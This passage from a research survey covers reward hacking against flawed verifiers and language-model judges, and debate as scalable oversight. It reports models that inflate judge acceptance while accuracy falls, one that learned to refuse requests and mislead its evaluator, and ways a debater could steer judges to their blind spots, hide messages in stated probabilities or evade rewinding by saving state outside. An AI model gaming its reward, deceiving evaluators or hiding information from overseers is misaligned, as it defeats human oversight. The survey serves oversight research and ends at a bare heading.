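The engineer has carried out what Moya and colleagues call an audit, which shows whether one accepted response is actually correct. Auditing A settles whether A or B was the error. The resulting label is harder to use in training, because A and B may depend on many of the same parameters. If the model learns to avoid B, it may also produce less of the correct work that resembles B.

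The solution is to remove any component of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must then go to correct responses, since these are the only other accepted work. This guarantee holds only if audits cover every accepted error the model might produce and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards those errors. It also assumes exact, continuous updates, whereas real training takes finite steps based on samples.

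The team tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended with the right two digits but was wrong before that, so copying it earned a reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When every accepted answer was audited during training, 97.2% were correct, and when a random quarter were audited, 95.2% were correct.

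The theorem assumes complete coverage, so the result for a quarter of the answers is better than it guarantees. Every prompt offered the same shortcut, which probably helped because a few labels then gave information about all the other errors. The result doesn't show how many audits a system needs when its errors are more varied.

Gupta and Joshi describe a less encouraging experiment, in which a trusted verifier replaced a flawed one at regular intervals. Using the trusted verifier on every tenth step was enough to make an otherwise permanent plateau in accuracy temporary. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the flawed verifier rewarded.

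### How much error can training tolerate?

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter in practice. Some have found that training works almost as well with a noisy verifier as with a perfect one, but others have seen a few errors ruin a model. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the studies are compatible because they concern different kinds of error.

An error is random if, given whether the response is correct, it doesn't depend on anything else about the response. With a false-accept rate a and a false-reject rate b, a wrong response receives an average reward of a and a correct one receives 1 − b. The difference between them is

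J = 1 − a − b.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the direction of learning depends only on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and the model should learn the same thing as it would from a perfect verifier, but from a weaker signal. If both error rates are 50%, J is 0 and the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

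Several of the experiments in the survey fit this account. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Clean rewards raised it to 75.85%. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of the groups lowered the score by less than two points. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, summarize that work more favourably, as a loss of less than one point with up to 20% noise.

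However, the tolerance depends heavily on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though J was still 0.4. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, reversing only 10% of verdicts individually, rather than in whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

A verifier's error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the response, and exploitable if the model can learn to produce that feature. In one experiment on arithmetic problems, training against a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a certain trigger word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much the trigger improved the reward and how often the model produced it before training, so an error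 the model never comes across may do no harm.

Some false accepts are systematic but hard to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, for example, Gupta and Joshi report that weak test suites raised the training reward by 8.37 points but had no effect on accuracy on other problems, and that the wrong programs the suites accepted did not become more common over 800 training steps. Answer keys containing the model's own typical mistakes did more damage, lowering average accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all were.

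A higher benchmark score doesn't always mean the verifier was any good. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, even though their J was 0. The gains largely disappeared on a newer test, and Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. This explanation is disputed, but it matters beyond this one result because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. None of these studies trained agents on long tasks.

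### Errors that change the ranking

Few studies can measure how far a verifier is from the truth, because most use another imperfect verifier as the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where the truth can be computed exactly. A policy allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out which features determined each decision. The model must explain the decision, and its true score depends on whether it cites those features and no others.

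The team trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against several flawed ones, while using the exact verifier to record the true scores. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

| Verifier used for training | True score afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) | The explanations became more accurate |
| Accepts irrelevant reasons as long as the cited ones are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) | The model cited more and more features |
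| Checks only whether the answer says "allow" or "block" correctly | 0.714 | 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing |
| Misreads each feature with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.821, 0.678 and 0.641 | More noise left the model with a lower true score |
| Has one policy rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 (two runs) | No clear harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanations | 0.865 | No clear harm |

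The first run with the verifier that accepted irrelevant reasons ended with a verifier score of 0.940 and a true score of 0.667. A typical explanation late in training cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The verifier couldn't penalize the extra features, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

The verifier with a missing rule did little harm because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. If a verifier scores every attempt in a group 0.3 too low, subtracting the group's average removes the error. Training therefore depends on whether the verifier ranks the attempts correctly, so Arunkumar and colleagues measured, before any training, how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The verifier that checked only the decision had an error rate of 50.4%, no better than chance,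 and the one that accepted padding had an error rate of 20.8%. Removing the most influential rule from the policy changed 10.1% of all decisions but produced a ranking error of only 4.2%.

For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underestimated it. An overestimate can reward a particular kind of bad work, which the model then learns to produce, while an underestimate mostly wastes the signal from good work. Training against the verifier that accepted padding gave a lower true score than training against the exact one in all 10 comparisons using other software and models, and by more than two standard errors in 7 of them. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the team couldn't explain why it was smaller.

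In this experiment, 15% random noise left the model worse than it had started. This figure isn't comparable with Plesner and colleagues' 15%, because here it applies to each of ten features. The chance of at least one misreading in an explanation is therefore 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. A claim that training can tolerate 15% noise means little unless it specifies what the noise affects.

### Errors that many tasks share

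Two verifiers with the same false-accept rate can have very different effects on training. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The model had to solve the 64 multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each one, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs every multiplication had a different wrong answer, and in others many or all of them shared the same one. The verifier accepted 64 wrong question-answer pairs in every run, so an ordinary audit would have given it the same error rate each time.

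The difference arises because a model uses the same parameters for every question. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one question, training makes that answer more likely on other questions too, and when it rejects the answer on another question, training makes it less likely on all of them. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on only one question, rejections on the other 63 therefore counteract the increase, but there are no rejections to counteract it if the verifier accepts the answer on all 64.

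Before training, an average of 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed the verifier on only one question, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and 97.4% of all answers were correct. When the same wrong answer passed on every question, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. Runs varied too much to establish that this was an increase. With larger training steps, however, the share rose by 60 percentage points, and all ten runs got worse. The effect disappeared when every question had its own copy of the model.

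In another experiment, the verifier accepted both a shared wrong answer and scattered ones, and the team removed one fault or the other. Both repairs eliminated the same number of accepted wrong pairs, but removing the shared wrong answer led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, or 38 points higher with larger training steps. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it could not be used to tell which repair was better.

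Li and colleagues also explain why some studies find that training neither adds nor removes accepted errors. Suppose training includes a penalty for departing from the original model π₀ and finds the best possible compromise between the penalty and the reward. The probability of answer y to question x is then proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β),

where R is the verdict and β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer has its probability multiplied by the same factor, so for each question the wrong share of accepted answers stays exactly as it was. Real training takes a limited number of steps with shared parameters and may end far from this ideal. A strong penalty brings it closer, but that isn't always an improvement. With scattered errors, a penalty of β = 0.3 stopped training from removing them, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

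They suggest this could account for much of the disagreement about real models. A model can exploit a gap in one project's tests only on that project, but it could rewrite the test file on any project that allows it. Models might therefore unlearn the first kind of error and learn the second. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely the accepted errors were shared in the earlier studies, and the multiplication model had only about 100,000 parameters.

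The verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors will harm a payroll agent trained against it. If the errors are random, the agent will probably learn more slowly and may end up somewhat worse. At the same error rate, the harm can be far greater if the agent can find a type of wrong answer that the verifier accepts on many tasks.

### Training against a model judge

When a language model supplies the reward, the model being trained can often exploit its mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K mathematics questions, using judges that saw the question and the solution but not the correct answer. Average accuracy on new questions never improved by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

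The severity varied greatly between judges. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. With the best judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

The accepted errors looked like ordinary solutions. In one, which a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

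To test whether the judges had caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge was the cause for that model. The smaller model showed no clear improvement. The training logs were also misleading, because the accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the cases Wang checked, this was mostly because the models more consistently gave the answers that were already most likely.

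Wang's results give little support to the idea that a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the model it supervises. In a comparison chosen in advance, the model fooled the judge 3.5 times sooner in the pairing with the larger gap in ability. The judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones was a better guide than the gap to how badly the model eventually fooled it, although 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Size alone was not a reliable guide either. Among three judges with seven to eight billion parameters, Qwen later accepted about 37% of the kinds of wrong answer it had initially rejected, compared with about 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

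A judge's accuracy before training can also be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They trained smaller judges to agree with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the standard. One judge with 14 billion parameters scored responses immediately, and another with 4 billion reasoned at length first. On a fixed set of responses, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the standard slightly better, with an agreement score of 87.8 against 85.9.

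Every model trained against a judge that scored immediately ended up with nearly perfect marks from that judge and poor ones from the standard, a stronger judge held back from training. Larger judges only delayed this. Models trained against the reasoning judges got good marks from both. But when the team read the responses, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to refuse the requests and mislead the evaluator about the quality of its refusals, consistently across more than 100 examples. It also beat the reference model 89.6% of the time on a separate creative-writing benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. A stronger judge held back from training is therefore not a safe substitute for ground truth, since the model may learn to exploit errors that both judges share.

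In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K questions, judge its own answers without a key, and train on its preferences. The model answered without reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Training on correct labels instead did not inflate its acceptance rate.

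Judges that had played no part in the training made many of the same mistakes. Llama's false-accept rate on the model's answers rose from 48% to 57%, Gemma's from 76% to 92%, and a larger Qwen model's from 57% to 77%. The rate still rose from 44% to 65% when a panel of three judges from different families had to agree. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the rate reached 73%.

The opportunity for this kind of hacking depends on how often the model is wrong. If its accuracy is A, the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

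(1 − A)a − Ab,

which can't be more than 1 − A. A model that is right 20% of the time can appear up to 80 points better than it is, but one that is right 90% of the time has only 10 points to gain. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the difference was only 8.6 points. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where a developer has most reason to train it.

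Zhou also found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. Its false-accept rate was then 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer while working. When it was only told to recompute the answer before giving a verdict, the rate was 71.9%. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. This judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its false-accept rate should have been at most about 7%. The much higher rate under the recompute instruction means that the model's answer had influenced the judge's calculation. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and its verdict served as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training.

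Having the judge commit to its own answer first requires answers that are easy to compare and a judge that can solve the problem. On programming problems, Zhou measured how much more often a judge accepted its favourite of 16 programs than that favourite was correct. Committing first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with eight billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge that can't solve the problem needs outside help, which proponents of debate would get from an opponent with a reason to point out errors.

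## Can debate, in theory, let a weak judge certify work it could not check alone?

A judge who can't check a long piece of work may still be able to check one line of it, and debate is a way to find the line that matters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks whichever AI gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

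A debate follows a single line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can settle this point without hearing about beaches or the weather. If both sides chose their best arguments, the outcome is also evidence about all the lines of argument they didn't take. This depends on whether, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

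### From 1,024 payslips to one

Suppose Alice reports that a company with 1,024 employees owes $51,500 in overtime this month, when the correct total is $51,200. The judge has time to check one payslip. If Bob knows the correct figures, that is enough:

1. Alice splits the total between two groups of 512 employees, $25,600 for one and $25,900 for the other. The judge confirms that the two figures add up to $51,500.
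2. Two correct figures can't add up to a wrong total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob contests the $25,900.
3. Alice splits the $25,900 between two groups of 256, and Bob again contests a figure that is wrong.
4. After ten halvings, the dispute concerns one employee. Alice has claimed $350, the timesheet supports only $50, and Bob wins.

The judge has done ten additions and read one timesheet. Alice can move the error from one group to another, but she can't remove it. If she had reported the correct total and split it correctly, she would have won, because every figure Bob could contest would have been right. Her best strategy is therefore to report the correct total.

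Debate saves more checking as the task gets larger. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to some limit. With a limit of 2^100, testing every number would take about 10^30 checks, while a debate needs 100 halvings of the range and one check.

The judge saves this work only because Bob knows where the error is. If only one payslip were wrong and Bob chose halves at random, he would reach it in one debate out of 1,024, which is no better than the judge picking a payslip at random.

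### What the PSPACE theorem says

Irving and colleagues generalize the example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution and H checks it, the class grows to NP. Longer debates extend it further, reaching PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

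The theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer. The proof uses the fact that any such question q can take the form

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Alice chooses the values that follow "there is" and Bob those that follow "for every". Alice can always win if the statement is true, and Bob can always win if it is false.

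The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computing this takes, and that H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. They worry that a human judge who already believes something false may not give it up, and that a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies the opponent can't refute. If Alice has to simulate a process with random steps, she can also pick outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a wildly unlikely result.

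Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can decide a debate by reading very few bits. Suppose Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob names one gate where he says she went wrong. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to identify that gate, then three more for its claimed output and its two inputs. With about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. They prove that every problem a debate of polynomial length can decide has a protocol in which the number of bits the judge reads is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, and the count doesn't include how hard each bit is to judge.

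### What an honest debater can afford

Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one may be unable to find the winning reply that the theorem guarantees. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, yet wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the work is.

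In the basic version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If an AI system drafted a legal contract, people might have to rule on only a few sentences. However, the whole argument must be written in a form that people could check if they had enough time.

People don't always agree, so a single person's answer depends partly on chance. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle whose answers it takes as given, and a more advanced version lets those answers vary at random. Suppose that in a debate about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice wants to exclude a study for bad methods. She has to state what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. The protocol then draws a "yes" with 75% probability, using a random number to which both debaters contribute so that neither can choose a convenient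 outcome. If Bob disputes the 75%, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice loses if the share who agree differs too much from her figure.

Small errors in such figures could still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that changing each judgement's probability by at most δ changes the final answer's probability by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Under this condition, a correct claim wins at least 60% of debates and an incorrect one at most 40%. Taking the majority verdict of repeated debates widens the gap.

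A fixed number of human judgements can still be large. When Bob disputes a figure, the published protocol calls for 192d² log 100 samples of human judgement, where d is 150 × K, rounded up. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 million samples. A version of the proof that the team checked in Lean uses different constants.

This method handles disagreement but does not correct shared mistakes. If 75% of people would wrongly call the study flawed, Alice has to answer 75% to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

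### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument can take a lot of work. For software, it would mean documenting why every piece of the code is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore returns to splitting claims into parts. The main obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes saw in experiments and described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can tell which one is false.

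In a slightly altered version of their example, x is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To find it, Bob would have to factor x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

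Prover-estimator debate reverses the roles. Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and Alice has to choose one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until a person can settle it. If Alice said "too low", she receives

(1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) − Bob's probability,

and if she said "too high", she receives the negative of this. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because he wins unless Alice can find a flaw in his estimates.

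The paper proves that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, using a limited multiple of the computation she uses. For a claim split into q parts, that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten. So the proof is useful only if each claim is split into a few parts.

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates. Suppose x is prime, so all ten claims are true, but Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% probability. He is completely wrong about x but only ten percentage points off on each part, so Alice gains little by correcting him. To give an honest Alice a reliable advantage, the protocol requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

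An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10. An argument from many sources can be much more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the argument concludes that a majority do. Overturning that conclusion would require discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies. If a random quarter turn out to be flawed, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being flawed and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. After d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10.

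If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol may reject correct work, but she still can't gain by cheating. Rejecting correct work is safer than accepting wrong work, but it is a severe limitation for mathematical proofs and for programs that one wrong line can ruin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked Lean proofs for the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it relied on a faulty definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and corrected the error.

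### Checking an argument without knowing where it fails

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler rule. When Alice splits a claim into parts, Bob can either contest one of them or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. If he shows that it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately.

Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method and concludes that a majority do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob contests one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one, so he doesn't have to know which ones are false. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob could object to the argument itself.

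With d levels of splitting, Bob's chance of exposing a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρ^d. For a ρ of 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 290 debates would expose a lie with 99% probability. If every claim had 99 parts, checking all the claims at the bottom level instead would take almost a million judgements. Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question.

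Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that their protocol is nearly the best possible. Any protocol that can only ask human judges questions, and assumes nothing about how they reach their answers, needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a false part. The payroll total is sure to be right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, which gives 2^10, or 1,024. If Bob doesn't know where the error is, the debate therefore takes about as much work as checking every payslip. Debate reduces the work only when the opponent can find the flaw or the conclusion could still hold despite a few flaws.

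### What the verdict certifies

These theorems all take human judgement as their standard. Let M be a procedure that people would endorse but lack the resources to carry out in full, such as reading all 1,024 timesheets, applying the overtime rule to each and adding up the results. Let H be the human judgement used to answer the procedure's questions. A successful debate certifies M(H), the answer that M would give if people answered every question.

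A debate's verdict is validator-relative truth, but by a demanding standard. A test suite certifies results only for three invented employees, while a debate can certify the result a complete review would have reached, even though nobody carried one out. But if the reviewers would all have misread the rule about paid holidays, even a perfect debate will confirm the wrong total.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks what would make M(H) trustworthy when H is sometimes wrong. M can reduce random errors by asking the same question several times, but systematic errors require different questions. For example, if people regularly misjudge holiday overtime from a timesheet but understand the relevant contract clause, M could ask them about the clause. A wrong answer does no harm if M would have reached the same conclusion with the right one. Irving notes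 that systematic human error is a recognized weak point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025).

### Steering the dispute to a question the judge gets wrong

Suppose people misjudge 1% of payslips, or about ten of the 1,024. A person who checks a random payslip is then wrong 1% of the time. In a debate, a dishonest Alice can steer the judge to one of those ten by putting her extra $300 there, perhaps on an employee whose night shifts confuse everyone who reads the timesheet. Bob correctly halves the dispute down to that employee, but the judge still accepts Alice's figure.

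A dishonest Bob can likewise get a correct total rejected by leading the debate to a payslip where people see an error that isn't there. In both cases the judge is wrong every time, even though only 1% of the payslips are confusing.

Large tasks almost always offer such an opportunity. If people misjudge a random 1% of small questions, the chance that a task contains at least one of them is about 10% for 10 questions, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,024. The honest side may be able to explain the confusing timesheet, but its success then depends on how the judge responds to explanations, which the theorems take for granted.

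A debater has to know about a weakness to exploit it, and it can learn this in training, which rewards whatever wins. The 2018 paper gives an early example of how errors concentrate. Its judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won for 88.9% of the images. Debate helped a great deal, but the successful lies were concentrated on false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, whereas the errors with random pixels had been more scattered. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest one couldn't point to a blank space where an 8 would have ink.

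Human judges have predictable weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

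### Juries

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the steering argument and proposes a partial remedy in which a jury of people judges the debate.

A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each juror misjudges a random 1% of payslips, independently of the others, and the majority decides. A jury of three then has about a 0.03% chance of misjudging a given payslip, and a 26% chance of misjudging at least one of the 1,024. With five jurors, the second chance falls to about 1%, so a dishonest debater could usually find no payslip that the jury would misjudge.

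When jurors tend to make the same mistakes, a majority vote can amplify their errors, as Voudouris points out and Iyengar found with model judges. Suppose each juror independently has a 60% chance of misreading a confusing timesheet. A majority of five will then be wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. A debater who can choose the question will choose one that each juror is likely to get wrong.

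A formula that Laddha and colleagues give for panels of model judges shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit. If the errors of K judges have an average correlation of r, then averaging their verdicts reduces random variation only as much as

K / [1 + (K − 1)r]

independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth about two, which is also the result announced in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). A jury for debate would therefore need people who make different mistakes, and choosing them requires some knowledge of what those mistakes are.

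### Letting the opponent cancel some answers

Irving's proposal requires a limit on how often the judges are wrong, but not knowledge of which questions they get wrong. Assume H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, which describes how often each kind of question comes up. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may then replace the human answers to any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such replacement. Some correct claims will fail under this protocol.

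Bob has to commit to a rule for which answers he will replace, and writing it out could take enormous space. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob instead. The copy outputs whether it would reject a given answer, and the protocol resets it after each question so that its decisions are consistent. Testing it on random questions from μ shows whether it rejects too many answers.

The difficulty is choosing μ. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters may lead them to strange questions that almost never come up otherwise. An operator can see which questions debates reach, but an error rate measured on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how often people err on those.

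The allowance can also be too large. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai points out that the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could replace every answer that matters. For example, if μ covers a million questions equally, an ε of 1% lets Bob replace 10,000 answers, enough to cancel all 1,024 payslips. No argument based on payslips could then succeed. Irving replies that teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for estimating ε. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then reduce it slightly, but this chooses ε for practicality rather than safety.

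### Rewinding a single model

Debate theory assumes that one debater argues for the right answer. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) do without this assumption in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. In their method, the overseer saves an AI model's exact state and restores it later, which can't be done with a person. The restored model has no memory of what happened in between.

The method works for a fixed computation whose result would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers changed. The model first settles on an answer to every question in the computation, and the overseer checks that the claimed result follows from those answers. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the overseer can find a wrong one by asking people a random sample of the questions. Before asking the model for each answer, the overseer resets it to its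 state just after it settled on the answers, so that it can't adapt an answer to what the overseer has already asked.

With an ε of 5%, a random sample of 100 answers would miss every false one less than 1% of the time. Random sampling also protects against steering, because the model doesn't choose which questions people see. If people misjudge 1% of the questions in this computation, a dishonest model's false answers to those questions could go unnoticed, but more than 4% of its answers would still be detectably false. A sample of 100 would miss all of the detectable ones less than 2% of the time.

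Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a digit-recognition program in place of human judgement. The overseer made a median of about 76 queries, even when direct computation would have needed 67 million. The protocol ran faster than direct computation only when the latter needed more than about seven million queries.

The method doesn't suit the payroll total, which changes if even one payslip changes. It also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore. An agent that can write to an outside file could save the questions for later use, so the overseer would have to run the agent in a closed environment.

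### True verdicts from slanted evidence

Even if debate always reaches the right verdict, it can mislead the person who reads it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in many ways and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose Alice correctly argues that a payroll patch works, but picks only evidence that makes a former contractor look careless. Her opponent, Bob, has no reason to object, since the contractor doesn't affect the verdict. The judge rules correctly but also comes to think the contractor was careless, which nobody tested.

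Holland and colleagues show the problem mathematically in the doubly-efficient protocol with random human answers. The judge allows Alice's stated probabilities to be slightly off. With K = 1, the published tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Alice can shift each probability slightly up or down to encode a message about something else and still win. Each round carries very little information, because the amount grows with the square of the shift, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

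As a partial defence, they let the opponent look for persistent shifts across a moving window of rounds, not just a single clearly wrong figure. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they studied. A debater could still slant a transcript in other ways without changing the verdict.

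## Do debate judges reach accurate verdicts in experiments?

The theorems about debate take the judge's answers as given and assume that debaters find their best arguments. In practice, judges misread arguments and debaters miss good ones, so only experiments can show how often the right side wins. Most researchers show a judge a debate between models that were not trained to debate, and measure whether this makes the judge's verdicts more accurate. A few also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which is a harder test because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

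### Does hearing a debate improve a verdict?

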